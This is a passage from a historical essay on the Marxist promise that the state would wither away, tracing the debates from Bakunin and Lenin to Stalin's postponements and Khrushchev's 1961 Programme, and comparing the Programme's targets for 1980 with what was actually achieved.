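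Bakunin's view seems stronger once the state owns everything. A factory's legal owners matter to its workers because they can hire and dismiss people, set wages and decide what happens to the product. Officials who can do these things have much of an owner's power, even if they cannot sell the factory or leave it to their children. Marx partly recognised the danger in 1871 when he praised workmen's wages and instant recall for officials, since these safeguards would have had little purpose unless office could tempt people to serve themselves. In his notes on Bakunin he gave them much less attention and relied mainly on the disappearance of classes. The Yugoslav communist Milovan Djilas took up Bakunin's side in the 1950s.

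In 1872 Engels asked how anarchists would run a railway or steer a ship if nobody had the final say. Draper thinks this objection destroys their position, because a community that rejects all authority cannot enforce even a majority vote. Admirers of Bakunin reply that he accepted organisation but opposed the right to command. Organisation without that right may work for a club, whose members can leave, but it is harder to see how it would work for a railway through a village where most people do not want it.

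### The charge against Bakunin

Marx and Engels also replied that Bakunin wanted to direct the revolution himself. In 1869 the International made his Alliance of Socialist Democracy disband as a separate body before it would admit the Alliance's sections. Marx and Engels accused him of keeping the Alliance going in secret. In 1870 Bakunin told Albert Richard, a supporter in Lyon, that their associates should be invisible pilots of the revolution and exercise a collective dictatorship without titles or official powers. Draper lists Bakunin among the many early socialists who accepted revolutionary dictatorship in some form.

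Even *Statism and Anarchy* gives a special role to a few young people from the middle and upper classes who join the workers. Bakunin wrote that their knowledge and ability to organise were essential to victory. His defenders distinguish this from government. Bakunin wanted to abolish official and privileged influence but not the natural influence that one person has on another, according to a passage that K. J. Kenafick quotes in his foreword to Bakunin's *Marxism, Freedom, and the State* (1950). The difference is real, since a secret society without police cannot imprison people who ignore its advice. But secret leadership has a serious drawback by the Commune's standards, because voters cannot recall leaders whose names they do not know.

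The charge weakens Bakunin's claim to offer an alternative, but it does little to help Marx's theory. If even a sworn enemy of government ended up designing a hidden leadership, that is some reason to think revolutions tend to produce a minority that directs them.

### What would count as evidence

Suppose a revolution takes the means of production out of private hands and the former owners can no longer resist. Marx's theory would gain support if officials then returned to ordinary work when voters recalled them, lived much as other workers did, and needed fewer police and prisons each decade. Bakunin's would gain support if officials kept better housing and schooling for themselves, chose their own successors and used force against workers who tried to remove them. The evidence for Bakunin's theory would be especially strong if this happened in peacetime, after the old owners had gone.

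Each side could also explain away evidence against its theory. A Marxist could say that classes must still exist because the state had not disappeared, or that the country had too little industry for the theory to apply. The second excuse is more defensible because Marx stated that condition in advance, but a government that used it would also have to explain why it had expected its own rule to be temporary. An anarchist could call any elected committee a new form of slavery. To keep that charge from applying to every committee, Bakunin's supporters would need to point to privileges that officials held and other people could not take away.

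Bakunin expected elected officials to become masters too, so a government that kept the Commune's safeguards of elections and recall for decades would be a harder test of his prediction than one that abolished them. If a revolutionary party abolished them early on, Marxists could fairly say that it had not tried the arrangements Marx praised. Bakunin's supporters could reply that Marx had never explained who would stop the party from abolishing them.

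## Lenin's party and the promise of a self-abolishing state, 1902 to 1921

Marx never explained what a revolutionary party should do if the workers it spoke for disagreed with it. Vladimir Lenin, who led the most radical wing of Russian Marxism, explained in *What Is to Be Done?* (1902) how revolutionaries should organise under the tsar. In *The State and Revolution*, which he wrote in 1917, he explained how workers would govern and why their state would disappear, but he said very little about the party, which was running the state within months.

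### A party of professional revolutionaries

Russia in 1902 had no parliament, and political parties and strikes were illegal. Russian Marxists, who called themselves Social Democrats, worked in small local circles that the police kept breaking up. Some of them, whom Lenin called Economists, wanted to focus on disputes over pay and conditions. Lenin thought this would never bring down the tsar. He argued that workers relying only on their own efforts would learn to form unions but would not see that their interests conflicted with the whole political and social system. He wrote that this understanding "would have to be brought to them from without". Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of the German Social Democrats, had said much the same in a passage that *Socialist Consciousness and Intellectuals* reproduces.

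The rest of the argument was mostly about the police. The Economists had drafted rules for a secret workers' organisation with elected committees in every factory, subscriptions and monthly accounts. Lenin pointed out that this would give the police names and money to seize. He wanted trade unions to be as broad and loose as possible, alongside a small secret organisation of professional revolutionaries. This organisation would support promising workers so that they could leave the factory and go underground. He argued that many others could help at less risk if a few trained people handled the secret work.

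Critics called this undemocratic. Lenin answered that party democracy requires publicity and elections, and that members cannot elect people whose identities they must not know. The German party could be democratic because it worked in the open, but under the tsar, he wrote, broad party democracy was "a useless and harmful toy". Revolutionaries there would have to rely on mutual confidence and their readiness to get rid of unworthy members.

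Lenin's confidence was badly misplaced in at least one case. Roman Malinovsky, a gifted working-class speaker on the party's central committee, was also a police spy. When Malinovsky came under suspicion in 1914, Lenin believed his denials and attacked his accusers, as the historian Lars Lih recounts in *‘We must dream!’* (2010). Lenin admitted the truth only after the tsar fell and the police files became public.

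Lih is nevertheless Lenin's best-known defender on this subject. He thinks Lenin trusted workers, contrary to the usual reading that Lenin distrusted them and wanted a party of intellectuals to take their place. Lenin proposed to help overthrow the tsar with a newspaper smuggled in from abroad, which makes sense only if he expected workers to respond eagerly. Lenin also wanted workers to become leaders themselves. In *Scotching the myths about Lenin's `What is to be done'*, Lih adds that the party's immediate goal was political freedom, and that Lenin wanted an organisation as much like the open German party as the police would allow. Draper likewise says Lenin denied scores of times that he wanted a party made up only of professional revolutionaries.

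Lih is persuasive about what Lenin hoped for in 1902. If the party was secretive because of the police, its secrecy should have ended once they were gone, and in 1917 it largely did. The party recruited openly and argued in public. Two of its leaders, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, opposed the planned seizure of power in the press and soon held high office again. But Lenin's confidence that workers would follow the party did not commit him to accepting their decision if they chose another party. *Hegemony and Intervention*, an essay on the Lenin scholar Alan Shandro, criticizes Lih for making Lenin too orthodox and so replacing one myth with another.

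The Russian Social Democrats split in 1903 into Lenin's Bolsheviks and the Mensheviks, who wanted a looser party. The next year Leon Trotsky, then one of Lenin's opponents, warned that the kind of party Lenin wanted would put itself in the place of the working class. The party organisation would then replace the party, he wrote, the central committee would replace the organisation, and finally a single dictator would replace the central committee. Trotsky joined the Bolsheviks in 1917 and became one of the most powerful members of their government.

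### A state that would begin to disappear at once

After the tsar fell in March 1917, a Provisional Government took over alongside the soviets, councils elected by workers and soldiers. Lenin wrote *The State and Revolution* (Lenin 1918) in August and September 1917, while hiding from that government.

Lenin argued that workers had to break up the existing state's army, police and officialdom, not simply take them over, and put the whole armed population in their place. All officials would be elected, subject to recall and paid workmen's wages, safeguards he took from Marx's account of the Paris Commune. The state would begin to wither immediately, he reasoned, because a majority does not need a special force to hold down a minority. He compared the armed people to a crowd that steps in to stop a fight.

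Lenin also thought that governing had become easy. He argued that capitalism had organised railways, big factories and the post office so well that most official work consisted of checking and recording, which any literate person who knew basic arithmetic could do. Engineers would keep doing their jobs but take orders from armed workers instead of capitalists. Everyone would take a turn at administration, and people would come to follow the simple rules of social life out of habit, without enforcement. Workers could start on this "at once, overnight".

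Lenin's account leaves out the harder parts of running an economy. A clerk can record how much steel a mill produces, but somebody has to decide whether the steel should go to tractors or guns. People who cannot check an engineer's calculations will also find it hard to control him. Lenin also expected good habits to form partly because armed workers would punish cheats swiftly and severely.

Lenin gave no date for the end of the state, admitting that "we do not and cannot know" how soon it would come. He thought a state would have to outlive the capitalists, to enforce pay according to work, and would disappear completely only in Marx's higher phase of communism. A government could therefore defeat every capitalist in the country and still say it was too early for the state to disappear.

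In his 1970 introduction to the book, the Marxist political scientist Ralph Miliband found only three references to the party, two of them incidental. The third describes a vanguard capable of taking power and leading the whole people to socialism, but does not make clear whether that vanguard is the working class or the party. Lenin soon settled the question in favor of the party. In 1919 he said, "Yes, the dictatorship of one party!" and in 1921 he said that the dictatorship of the proletariat was impossible except through the Communist Party, as the Bolsheviks now called themselves. As early as March 1918, he had said that more than two further congresses would have to pass before anyone could say the state was dying away.

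### What happened to the safeguards

The Bolsheviks took power on 7 November 1917 (25 October in the old calendar). The congress of soviets that endorsed them set up a provisional government to rule only until a Constituent Assembly met. The Bolsheviks had accused the previous government of delaying the Assembly, and they let the elections go ahead later that month. They won just under a quarter of the vote, while the Socialist Revolutionaries, whose support came mainly from peasants, won about two-fifths.

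The Constituent Assembly met on 18 January 1918 and refused to endorse the Bolsheviks' programme. Guards closed the hall early the next morning, and the government dissolved the Assembly. Lenin argued that soviets were a higher form of democracy than a parliament. He also complained, reasonably, that the ballot was out of date because the Socialist Revolutionaries had drawn up their lists before their left wing broke away and sided with the Bolsheviks, though the obvious remedy for that was another election.

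The soviets remained, and the constitution of July 1918 let voters recall their deputies, but by 1921 voters could not replace the governing party. In the spring of 1918, Mensheviks and Socialist Revolutionaries had won majorities in soviet elections in a number of provincial cities. Local Bolsheviks disbanded soviets or refused to accept the results, as the historian Vladimir Brovkin has documented. In June the soviets' central executive committee expelled both parties. It later relaxed the ban, and Mensheviks still won seats in several cities in 1920, but the political police arrested many of their leaders early in 1921. Lenin said that year that the party had fused its authorities with those of the soviets and would keep them fused.

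Two days after taking power, the Bolshevik government gave itself the right to close newspapers that called for resistance or distorted the facts. It described the measure as temporary and promised to repeal it once public life returned to normal. By late summer 1918 the authorities had shut nearly all the opposition papers. In 1921 a Bolshevik worker, Gavril Miasnikov, asked Lenin to allow a free press at least for workers and peasants. Lenin replied that the bourgeoisie would use it and that allowing it would be political suicide. Lih recounts this exchange and contrasts it with Lenin's attitude in 1902, when he welcomed even police-run trade unions because he was sure workers would see through them.

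**Control of the factories and the army.** A decree of November 1917 let elected workers' committees supervise their employers. By March 1918 the government had put the railways under commissars with dictatorial powers, and in April Lenin called for workers to obey a single manager during working hours. By the end of 1920 one-man management was normal in large state enterprises. Tony Cliff, in *Revolution Besieged*, notes that Lenin drew up his economic plans in the spring of 1918 expecting peace, so he did not intend them as war measures, though industry was already collapsing. In early 1918 the government also founded a new standing army instead of relying on the armed people. It ended the election of officers and soon introduced conscription.

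In December 1917 the government created the Cheka (Extraordinary Commission), a political police force, to fight counter-revolution and sabotage. At first it was supposed to investigate suspects and hand them over for trial. From February 1918 it could shoot people without trial, and after an attempt on Lenin's life that August it took hostages and executed prisoners on a large scale. In 1922 the government replaced the Cheka with a new political police force.

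Lenin's government limited its ministers' pay to 500 roubles a month, roughly what a skilled worker earned, plus an allowance for dependants. In 1918 it began paying much more to engineers and other experts whom it could not otherwise attract. Lenin admitted that this was a step back from the principles of the Paris Commune. Party members' pay remained capped into the 1930s. But money bought little during the civil war, and senior officials had better rations and housing. Members complained about these privileges at a party conference in September 1920.

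### Kronstadt and the ban on factions

In March 1921, sailors at the Kronstadt naval base near Petrograd rebelled. They had been among the Bolsheviks' strongest supporters in 1917. They demanded new soviet elections by secret ballot, freedom of speech for workers, peasants and left-wing parties, the release of socialist prisoners, and equal rations. Much of this was close to what Lenin had promised in *The State and Revolution*.

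The government blamed the revolt on a tsarist general, and it sent troops across the ice to crush it. Thousands died, and tribunals sentenced about 2,000 people to death. The historian Paul Avrich found that the sailors had acted on their own, but that Russian émigrés hoped to use the base once the ice melted. The government therefore had some reason to hurry, but this does not explain why it refused to hold the elections even later.

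The party's tenth congress was meeting at the time. One group of delegates, the Workers' Opposition, wanted trade unions to run industry. On its last day the congress ordered all such groups to dissolve, and a secret clause let the leadership expel even central committee members by a two-thirds vote. Lenin presented the measure as a response to extreme danger. He opposed an amendment to permanently ban electing delegates on rival platforms, because he thought members might need to do so if a fundamental disagreement arose. Karl Radek, a leading Bolshevik, voted for the rule even though he said he sensed it might one day be used against its supporters.

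### Kautsky, Luxemburg and the Bolshevik replies

Kautsky attacked the Bolsheviks in *The Dictatorship of the Proletariat* in 1918. He argued that a class can dominate a society but cannot govern it, because governing requires an organisation, in practice a party. Since workers may support several parties, he reasoned, if one party suppresses the others, part of the working class is ruling over the rest. He also thought that a party which shut out the majority would have to rely on force and would make civil war more likely.

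Lenin replied later that year in *The Proletarian Revolution and the Renegade Kautsky*. He said that the old owners would still have money, education and foreign friends after losing power, and that no exploited class had ever beaten its rulers without force. He called Kautsky's claim that a class cannot govern absurd, because soviets let workers govern directly. This was a fair answer only as long as workers could choose who sat in the soviets. Lenin came close to conceding Kautsky's point in his 1919 and 1921 statements about the party's dictatorship.

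Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish-born revolutionary in a German prison, was harder to dismiss because she supported the Bolsheviks' seizure of power. In *The Russian Revolution*, written in 1918, she asked why they had not called new elections if the Constituent Assembly was out of date. Trotsky had said that elected bodies reflect voters' mood on election day. She answered that public opinion keeps influencing representatives after an election, and gave the example of England's Long Parliament in the 1640s.

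Rosa Luxemburg's main argument was that nobody had ever built a socialist economy, so the government would make many mistakes and could learn of them only from people who were free to point them out. Without elections and a free press, she predicted, public life would die out until a few dozen party leaders governed and workers met only to applaud them. She blamed much of the repression on war and on German workers' failure to help, and thought the real danger began when the Bolsheviks treated measures forced on them by circumstances as good in themselves.

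Luxemburg's allies published the essay only in 1922, three years after soldiers murdered her. Lenin said that year that she had been wrong in what she wrote in prison and had corrected most of her errors after her release. She backed workers' councils against a national assembly in Germany in late 1918, which gives his claim some support, but he did not answer her argument that a government needs critics to discover its mistakes.

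### Whether the war explains it

Many socialists have blamed circumstances. Full-scale civil war began in late May 1918, foreign armies intervened, and by 1921 Russia had less than half as many industrial workers as in 1917. No revolution in a richer country brought help. These circumstances go a long way toward explaining the conscript army, the food seizures and the scale of the killing.

Several of the measures came before the civil war, though. By the end of March 1918 the government had restricted the press, founded the Cheka, dissolved the Constituent Assembly and put commissars over the railways. The Bolsheviks' defenders can reply that they were in danger before the civil war too. Forces loyal to the fallen government marched on Petrograd within days of the seizure of power, and Germany was at war with Russia until March.

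Events after the civil war are stronger evidence against the claim that war forced the party's restrictions. The last large White army left Crimea in November 1920, so on that account the restrictions should have eased in 1921. Instead, the party arrested Mensheviks it had tolerated during the fighting and banned factions within its own ranks. The press restrictions, the political police, one-man management and the party's monopoly on power all outlasted the war by decades.

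The leaders could still reverse an emergency policy when they had to. The congress that banned factions also replaced the seizure of peasants' grain with a tax, and the government soon allowed private trade. Peasants had leverage because they had been planting less, hiding grain and revolting. People who wanted a free press or a contested election had much less leverage. In France, deputies who feared for their lives had been able to vote Robespierre out, but Lenin's government had closed the assembly that might have voted him out.

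Miliband thought that circumstances only aggravated a problem that would have arisen anywhere. He argued that a whole class cannot govern without organisations to speak for it, and that if only one organisation may do so, the class has no way to disagree. The events of 1921 support him. The war explains much of the harshness, but Lenin had described a state without saying who could make the party respect its safeguards. The ban on factions had no expiry date, and only a party congress could repeal it. Delegates who organised to win a majority for repeal would have been breaking the ban.

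## How the Soviet leadership postponed the end of the state and then set a date for communism, 1930 to 1986

By the end of 1929, Joseph Stalin, the Communist Party's general secretary since 1922, had beaten his rivals for Lenin's place, and his government was abolishing most of the private ownership that had survived the revolution. It shut down private trade, forced peasants into collective farms, and in 1930 and 1931 deported about 1.8 million people as "kulaks", or rich peasants. Engels had expected the state to start dying out at about this stage, and some party members wanted to know when that would happen.

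Stalin argued in his *Political Report of the Central Committee to the Sixteenth Congress* (1930) that the state had to grow before it could disappear. He was defending the policy of helping the Soviet Union's national cultures to flourish so that they could one day merge. He said the party treated the state in the same way, and called for the "highest development of state power" to prepare for its withering away. He granted that this was a contradiction, but said life was full of contradictions and Marx's method allowed for them.

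Under Stalin's formula, a growing police force counted as progress. A government can sensibly build up a power it means to give up, as countries do when they raise an army for a war, but Lenin had written in 1917 that workers needed a state that would begin to wither immediately. Anyone who took him at his word could treat that growth as evidence that something had gone wrong.

By January 1933 Stalin was describing a sharper class struggle and a stronger state as necessary steps towards a stateless society, according to Milestone Documents' *Joseph Stalin*. A year later, in *Stalin's Report to the Seventeenth Congress*, Stalin (1934) mocked members who thought a classless society would arrive by itself. He said, to laughter from the delegates, that these members had fallen into "foolish rapture" and wanted to lay down their arms and go to bed. He also told the delegates that nine-tenths of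 the blame for any failures now lay with the party's own people, because objective conditions had almost ceased to matter. The country had just been through a famine that killed more than five million people.

Soviet lawyers had to adjust to the postponement. Two of them, Liberman and Aleshin, had written that the state or its law began to wither in October 1917. Rezunov (1934), in *Conditions for the Withering Away of the State and Law*, replied that they had taken Lenin's words out of context. He expected the second five-year plan to eliminate the remaining classes, but warned that the state would not begin to die "exactly on January 1, 1938". He took from Lenin the argument that somebody would have to enforce pay according to work until there was plenty for everyone. Rezunov also quoted a 1923 speech in which Stalin said the Bolsheviks had once hoped to turn the state into an association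 of working people within a few short periods. Stalin added that this would need a better-educated population and a world safe enough for the country to do without a large army.

### The jurist who expected law to disappear

The best-known Soviet legal theorist, Evgeny Pashukanis, had built his theory on the withering of the state. In *The General Theory of Law and Marxism* (1924), he argued that law grows out of trade. People who exchange goods have to treat each other as separate owners with equal rights, and they need courts to settle their disputes. If a common plan replaced trade, people would still need technical rules, such as a railway timetable, but they would have no conflicting private claims for a court to settle. Pashukanis therefore thought that the law still in force in Soviet Russia was bourgeois law that was dying out, and that nobody should create a permanent socialist law.

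This became awkward once the government wanted strict laws to protect state property. A decree of August 1932 let courts impose the death penalty for stealing from a collective farm. Pashukanis had begun to revise his theory in 1930, and by 1936 he was writing that socialism needed a strong state and strong laws. He had also become a deputy commissar of justice and helped draft a new constitution. The political police arrested him in January 1937 and shot him that September. Andrei Vyshinsky, the prosecutor at the Moscow show trials, replaced him as the main authority on legal theory and defined law as rules that the state makes and enforces.

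The police killed many officials in 1937 who had no theory of law, so Pashukanis might have died whatever he had written in 1924. But his recantations did not protect him, and a lawyer would have needed great courage to revive his argument afterwards.

### Why the class struggle was supposed to get worse

Stalin had argued since 1928 that the class struggle would sharpen as the country advanced towards socialism, because the losing classes would fight harder. Nikolai Bukharin, a senior Bolshevik who opposed forcing the peasants, attacked this argument at a closed party meeting in April 1929. He said it implied that the struggle would be fiercest just before classes disappeared, so the country would be starving or in civil war as it reached socialism. In 1930 peasants rose against collectivisation in thousands of villages, which seemed to fit Stalin's prediction. But the risings are poor evidence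 that success by itself creates enemies, because the government had provoked them by taking the peasants' land and animals.

In *Stalin on Deficiencies in Party Work*, Stalin (1937) justified a much wider purge by telling the Central Committee that the remnants of the defeated classes would become more desperate with each party success. He called the belief that enemies grew tamer as the party succeeded a "rotten theory".

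He then addressed the evidence that others might use against him. He argued that an accused official's good work proved nothing, because a "wrecker", or saboteur, had to do good work from time to time to avoid exposure. Factories meeting their targets did not show that nobody was sabotaging them. The party's tens of millions of supporters were no reason to leave a handful of enemies alone.

An ordinary intelligence service faces a milder version of this problem, since a competent spy looks like a loyal official. But it can check its suspicions against independent evidence, such as an intercepted message, and a court can acquit the suspect. In 1937 and 1938 the Soviet police relied mainly on confessions, which they often got by beating people, and an officer who found too few enemies could be arrested next. By the police's own count, courts and special boards sentenced about 680,000 people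 to death in those two years.

Stalin's doctrine could not be tested, because he could interpret any result as a reason not to reduce the state's power. An explosion in a mine was evidence of sabotage, but years without one might only mean that the saboteurs were waiting. Under the doctrine, the state needed more power to save a failing economy, but also to protect a successful one from enemies enraged by its success. Nikita Khrushchev, who led the party after Stalin's death in 1953, told a closed session in 1956 that Stalin had used the doctrine to justify mass terror.

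### A state that would outlast the arrival of communism

At the next party congress, in March 1939, Stalin (1939) said that some comrades were asking why the party did not help the state to die, now that it had abolished the exploiting classes and there was nobody left to suppress. He agreed that those classes were gone. He said that the state no longer used military force against people at home, and that its police and intelligence services were now directed against foreign enemies. He added that the state had taken on the task of protecting socialist property from thieves.

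Stalin said Engels's account of the state withering away was correct only if one ignored the outside world, or if socialism had already won in most countries. The Soviet Union was a single socialist country surrounded by capitalist ones, which he called "capitalist encirclement". He concluded that the state would remain even under communism unless the encirclement ended and the danger of attack passed. If a socialist encirclement replaced the capitalist one, the state would atrophy.

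Marx's higher phase of communism had no state, but Stalin now allowed for a communist society with an army, prisons and spies. In August 1938, a draft party programme repeated Engels's prediction that the state would wither away. Stalin wrote "Ha-ha-ha" beside it twice, according to archival research by Fokin, Pivovarov and Brandenberger in *Building communism by numbers*.

The foreign danger was real, as Germany invaded in June 1941 and about 27 million Soviet people died in the war. Engels had said little about what one socialist country should do among hostile neighbours, and encirclement was a good reason to keep an army, but it was a much weaker reason to keep so many people in prison. The labour camps held about 180,000 people at the start of 1930 and 1.3 million at the start of 1939, when the police were supposedly directed against enemies abroad. Stalin could explain this only by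 treating the prisoners as foreign agents or thieves. Trotsky, whom Stalin had expelled from the country in 1929, argued instead that officials had taken power from the workers and needed the police to keep it.

The new condition for ending the state also depended on foreign governments. Soviet citizens could have worked harder or studied more to help the state wither, but they could do nothing about capitalism in America.

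### The programmes that Stalin never published

The party's programme dated from 1919, and Stalin wanted a new one. In 1935 he told Vyacheslav Molotov that a constitution should record what the party had already achieved, while a programme should state what it was still trying to achieve. Fokin and colleagues trace the drafts that followed and show that many of the promises people associate with Khrushchev began under Stalin.

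Dmitry Manuilsky, an official of the Communist International, wrote the draft with the passage from Engels. He wanted the Soviet Union to overtake American steel and electricity output by 1955. He also promised collective farmers stone houses with running water and telephones, and said the state would eventually give out goods for free, starting with bread. A competing draft by the philosophers Mark Mitin and Pavel Yudin was more cautious in promising comforts, but still suggested that bread and meat might be free within about a decade. This round of drafting ended because of the war.

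In 1947 a commission under Andrei Zhdanov, one of Stalin's closest associates, tried again. Its members disagreed about what should become free first. When one of them proposed starting with education, health and cinemas, the chief planner, Nikolai Voznesensky, asked whether people would get cinemas and sanatoriums before bread. The final draft put food first, followed by essential manufactured goods, with distribution according to need to begin only as the economy allowed. Zhdanov died in 1948 and the party dropped the project.

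Neither set of drafts became public, so nobody outside the leadership could hold Stalin to them.

### The Programme of 1961

Khrushchev revived the idea in 1958. About a hundred economists, philosophers and statisticians worked on the text of the Programme at a sanatorium outside Moscow. Khrushchev read their manuscript in April 1961, dictated 46 pages of changes and warned against promises the party could not keep. But he insisted on saying that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in output per head by 1970. The newspapers printed the draft that summer, and by the editors' count almost 44 million people attended meetings about it. Many asked for better pensions and housing. The party congress adopted the Programme on 31 October.

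The Programme declared that the party would build communism "in the main" by 1980. Industrial output would grow about two and a half times in ten years and at least six times in twenty, and farm output would grow three and a half times by 1980. Every family would have its own flat, and rent, water, heating, city transport, lunches at work and nursery places would become free. The working week would fall to 35 hours by 1970 and then fall further. Detailed norms for what each person should consume lay behind the public text. The planners wanted annual meat consumption to rise from 32 kilograms per person in 1958 to 85 by 1975, and fruit from 10 kilograms to 106 by 1980.

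These norms set what people would receive and left them very little choice about it. The CIA's *Economic Implications of Khrushchev's Speech on the Party Program* (1961) predicted that the average Soviet citizen would be better off in 1980 but would have almost no say in the matter. It also judged that the promise of "free" services offered less than it seemed to, because consumers spent only a little over a tenth of their money on those services in 1960 and already paid most of the cost through indirect taxes.

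**The state of the whole people.** The Programme also announced that the dictatorship of the proletariat had completed its task inside the country and had given way to a "state of the whole people". The *Communist Manifesto* defines a state as one class's power to oppress another, so a state belonging to everyone should have been impossible. The Chinese leader Mao Zedong attacked the phrase as a betrayal of Marxism.

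Khrushchev reduced coercion. His government released most political prisoners, and by 1960 the camps and colonies held fewer than 600,000 people, down from about 2.5 million when Stalin died. He also handed some of the state's work to the public. Volunteer patrols helped keep order in the streets, and neighbours or workmates judged minor offences in "comrades' courts". This resembled Lenin's picture of armed citizens stepping in to stop a fight, but ordinary people could also punish harshly. Under a Russian law of May 1961, a meeting of workmates could vote to exile a "parasite", someone who avoided regular work, for two to five years if the local authorities approved.

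The party also adopted new rules limiting how long its leaders could serve. At every regular election, it had to replace at least a quarter of the Central Committee and of the Presidium, the small group that led the party. Presidium members would normally serve no more than three terms in a row, though the party could keep leaders of recognised authority for longer. Officials would have had to give up their posts to other party members, but voters still could not choose another party.

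The Programme indicated when Soviet families were due a flat, but gave no date for the end of the state or its political police. The state was to last until the complete victory of communism, and its disappearance also required the victory of socialism in the world at large. The party's leading role was supposed to grow in the meantime. Khrushchev had said in 1959 that capitalist encirclement no longer existed, since communists now governed much of eastern Europe and Asia. By the party's own account, part of Stalin's 1939 condition had therefore been met, and the leadership responded by setting a broader one.

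### The arithmetic of overtaking America

The promise to overtake the United States by 1970 was doubtful from the start, even if the Soviet plan succeeded. The CIA analysts estimated that Soviet industrial output at the end of 1960 was about 42 per cent of American output. Multiplying it by two and a half, as planned, would bring it to 105 per cent of the 1960 American level by 1970. But if American industry grew by 4.5 per cent a year, it would reach about 155 per cent of that level, and Soviet output would still be only roughly two-thirds of American output.

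To catch up with the United States in total output by 1970, the Soviet economy would have had to grow by about 14 per cent a year, but the plan required just under 10. On the same assumptions, the Soviet Union would draw level in about 1980, when its output would reach 252 and America's 241.

Khrushchev had promised to overtake America per head, which was harder because the Soviet Union had more people. With the two countries' actual 1970 populations, two-thirds of American output comes to about 57 per cent of the American level per head. Soviet officials claimed a higher starting point, of around 60 per cent. Even that would have left them slightly behind in total output in 1970 and almost a fifth behind per head, if America grew at the assumed rate. They could reach the target on paper only by assuming that America would grow much more slowly.

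The analysts also made mistakes. They thought the Soviet Union might well meet its broad industrial goal, but it fell short. By official Soviet figures, which tended to overstate growth, industrial output grew about 2.3 times in the first decade and four times over the two decades.

### What people had by 1980

The analysts correctly predicted that the Programme's target for agriculture would "almost certainly not be achieved", because it required growth of more than 6 per cent a year for two decades. The targets in the table below come from the CIA memorandum, and the results come from official Soviet statistics.

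| Product | 1960 | Target for 1980 | Reported for 1980 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity (billion kWh) | 292 | 2,700–3,000 | 1,294 |
| Steel (million tonnes) | 65 | 250 | 148 |
| Oil (million tonnes) | 148 | 690–710 | 603 |
| Meat (million tonnes) | 8.7 | 30–32 | 15.1 |
| Milk (million tonnes) | 62 | 170–180 | 91 |
| Eggs (billion) | 27 | 110–116 | 68 |
| Raw cotton (million tonnes) | 4.3 | 10–11 | 10.0 |

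Cotton came closest to its target, but investigators later found that officials in Uzbekistan had for years reported more cotton than was grown. The 1980 grain harvest was 189 million tonnes against a target of about 300 million, and the country was importing large amounts of grain.

People ate better than before. Official figures put meat consumption at about 58 kilograms a head in 1980, well above the level of the 1950s but far below the norm of 85. These figures counted lard and offal as meat. Fruit consumption reached 38 kilograms instead of 106, while sugar consumption was 44 kilograms, slightly more than the planned 43.

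Housing improved people's lives more than anything else in the Programme, but it also fell short of its target. The plan was to build 400 million square metres a year by the late 1970s, but construction stayed at a little over 100 million. According to official figures, more than 100 million people still moved into new or better housing in the decade to 1965. Many had shared a kitchen and bathroom with several other families. By about 1980, some 80 per cent of urban families had a flat to themselves. Housing never became free, but rents stayed very low.

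The working week was still about 41 hours in 1980, the maximum allowed by the 1977 constitution, although most workers had gained a second day off in 1967. The general public never got free lunches or free city transport, and a separate promise to abolish income tax lapsed in 1962. But collective farmers got state pensions from 1965 and a guaranteed wage soon afterwards, which mattered a great deal to them because the state had treated them worse than factory workers for thirty years. The share of families with a refrigerator rose from about 4 percent in 1960 to 86 percent in 1980.

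The Soviet Union had become much more comfortable in twenty years, so calling the Programme an empty promise would be unfair. But it had not become a society of abundance or caught up with America. The economists Gertrude Schroeder and Imogene Edwards estimated for the American Congress that Soviet consumption per head in 1976 was about a third of the American level. Shoppers still queued for meat, and men's life expectancy had fallen by about four years since the mid-1960s.

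### How the leaders withdrew the date

Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964. His successors, led by Leonid Brezhnev, left the Programme in force but stopped planning to fulfil it. The five-year plan they approved in 1966 aimed for 124 to 129 million tonnes of steel in 1970, down from the 145 million the Programme had promised. It also lowered the targets for oil and electricity.

Brezhnev then added a new stage before communism. In November 1967 he said that the country had built a "developed socialist society", and the 1977 constitution described this as a necessary stage on the way to communism. Party theorists could write about developed socialism at length without setting a target for meat production or a date when the stage would end. The leadership had returned to an end condition that only it could judge. When 1980 came, Moscow held the Olympic Games, and people joked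 that the Games had replaced communism.

Yuri Andropov, who succeeded Brezhnev in 1982, was more frank. In February 1983 he wrote that the country was only at the beginning of the long stage of developed socialism. That June he told the Central Committee that parts of the Programme no longer matched reality and that the party needed to revise it. The revised version, which a congress approved in March 1986 under Mikhail Gorbachev, gave no date for communism. The leadership now promised nearly every family its own flat or house by 2000, twenty years later than first promised, but the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

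### Who could have enforced the targets

Fokin and colleagues argue that the Programme was more rational than its reputation suggests. The leaders had no electoral mandate, so they needed another way to convince people that life would improve. They published targets that people could check against what was in their own kitchens, so missing them would mean admitting failure. Fokin and colleagues see this as an attempt at credible commitment. They think it helped stabilize the country after Stalin but later constrained reformers, who could not free prices or shift money away from consumption without breaking the bargain.

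Food prices give this argument some support. In June 1962 the government raised the price of meat by about 30 per cent and of butter by about 25 per cent. Workers at a locomotive factory in Novocherkassk went on strike and marched into the city centre, where soldiers shot into the crowd and killed more than twenty people. Courts sentenced seven others to death. The government kept the price rise but then held the basic state price of meat steady until 1991, which required enormous subsidies. Workers evidently had some leverage, because the leaders did not want another protest like the one in Novocherkassk.

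Fear of riots can stop a government from doubling the price of bread, but it is much less useful for making a government deliver a flat by a certain year. Fokin and his colleagues take the idea of credible commitment from the economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast, who developed it by studying England after 1688. Lenders there trusted the king's promises more because Parliament controlled taxation and had just replaced a king. Nobody in the Soviet Union had similar power over the leadership. Voters had one approved candidate on the ballot, and the national legislature met for a few days a year and voted as the party wished.

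The party also kept the power to choose the indicators and the timetable, as Fokin and colleagues acknowledge. Its government published the statistics, but it stopped printing infant mortality figures in the mid-1970s, when they were getting worse, and withheld the size of the grain harvest from 1981 to 1985. People could see that the shops were short of meat, but they could not find out how far the whole country had fallen behind, or vote for anyone who proposed to do better.

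Party officials had far more leverage than consumers. Khrushchev's colleagues could dismiss him, and many officials had resented the rule that a quarter of the Central Committee must be replaced at every regular election. The 1966 party congress abolished the quotas and the three-term limit, leaving only a general statement that the party should renew its leadership. Brezhnev stayed in office until he died in 1982.

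## Theories of a new ruling class, 1899 to 1980

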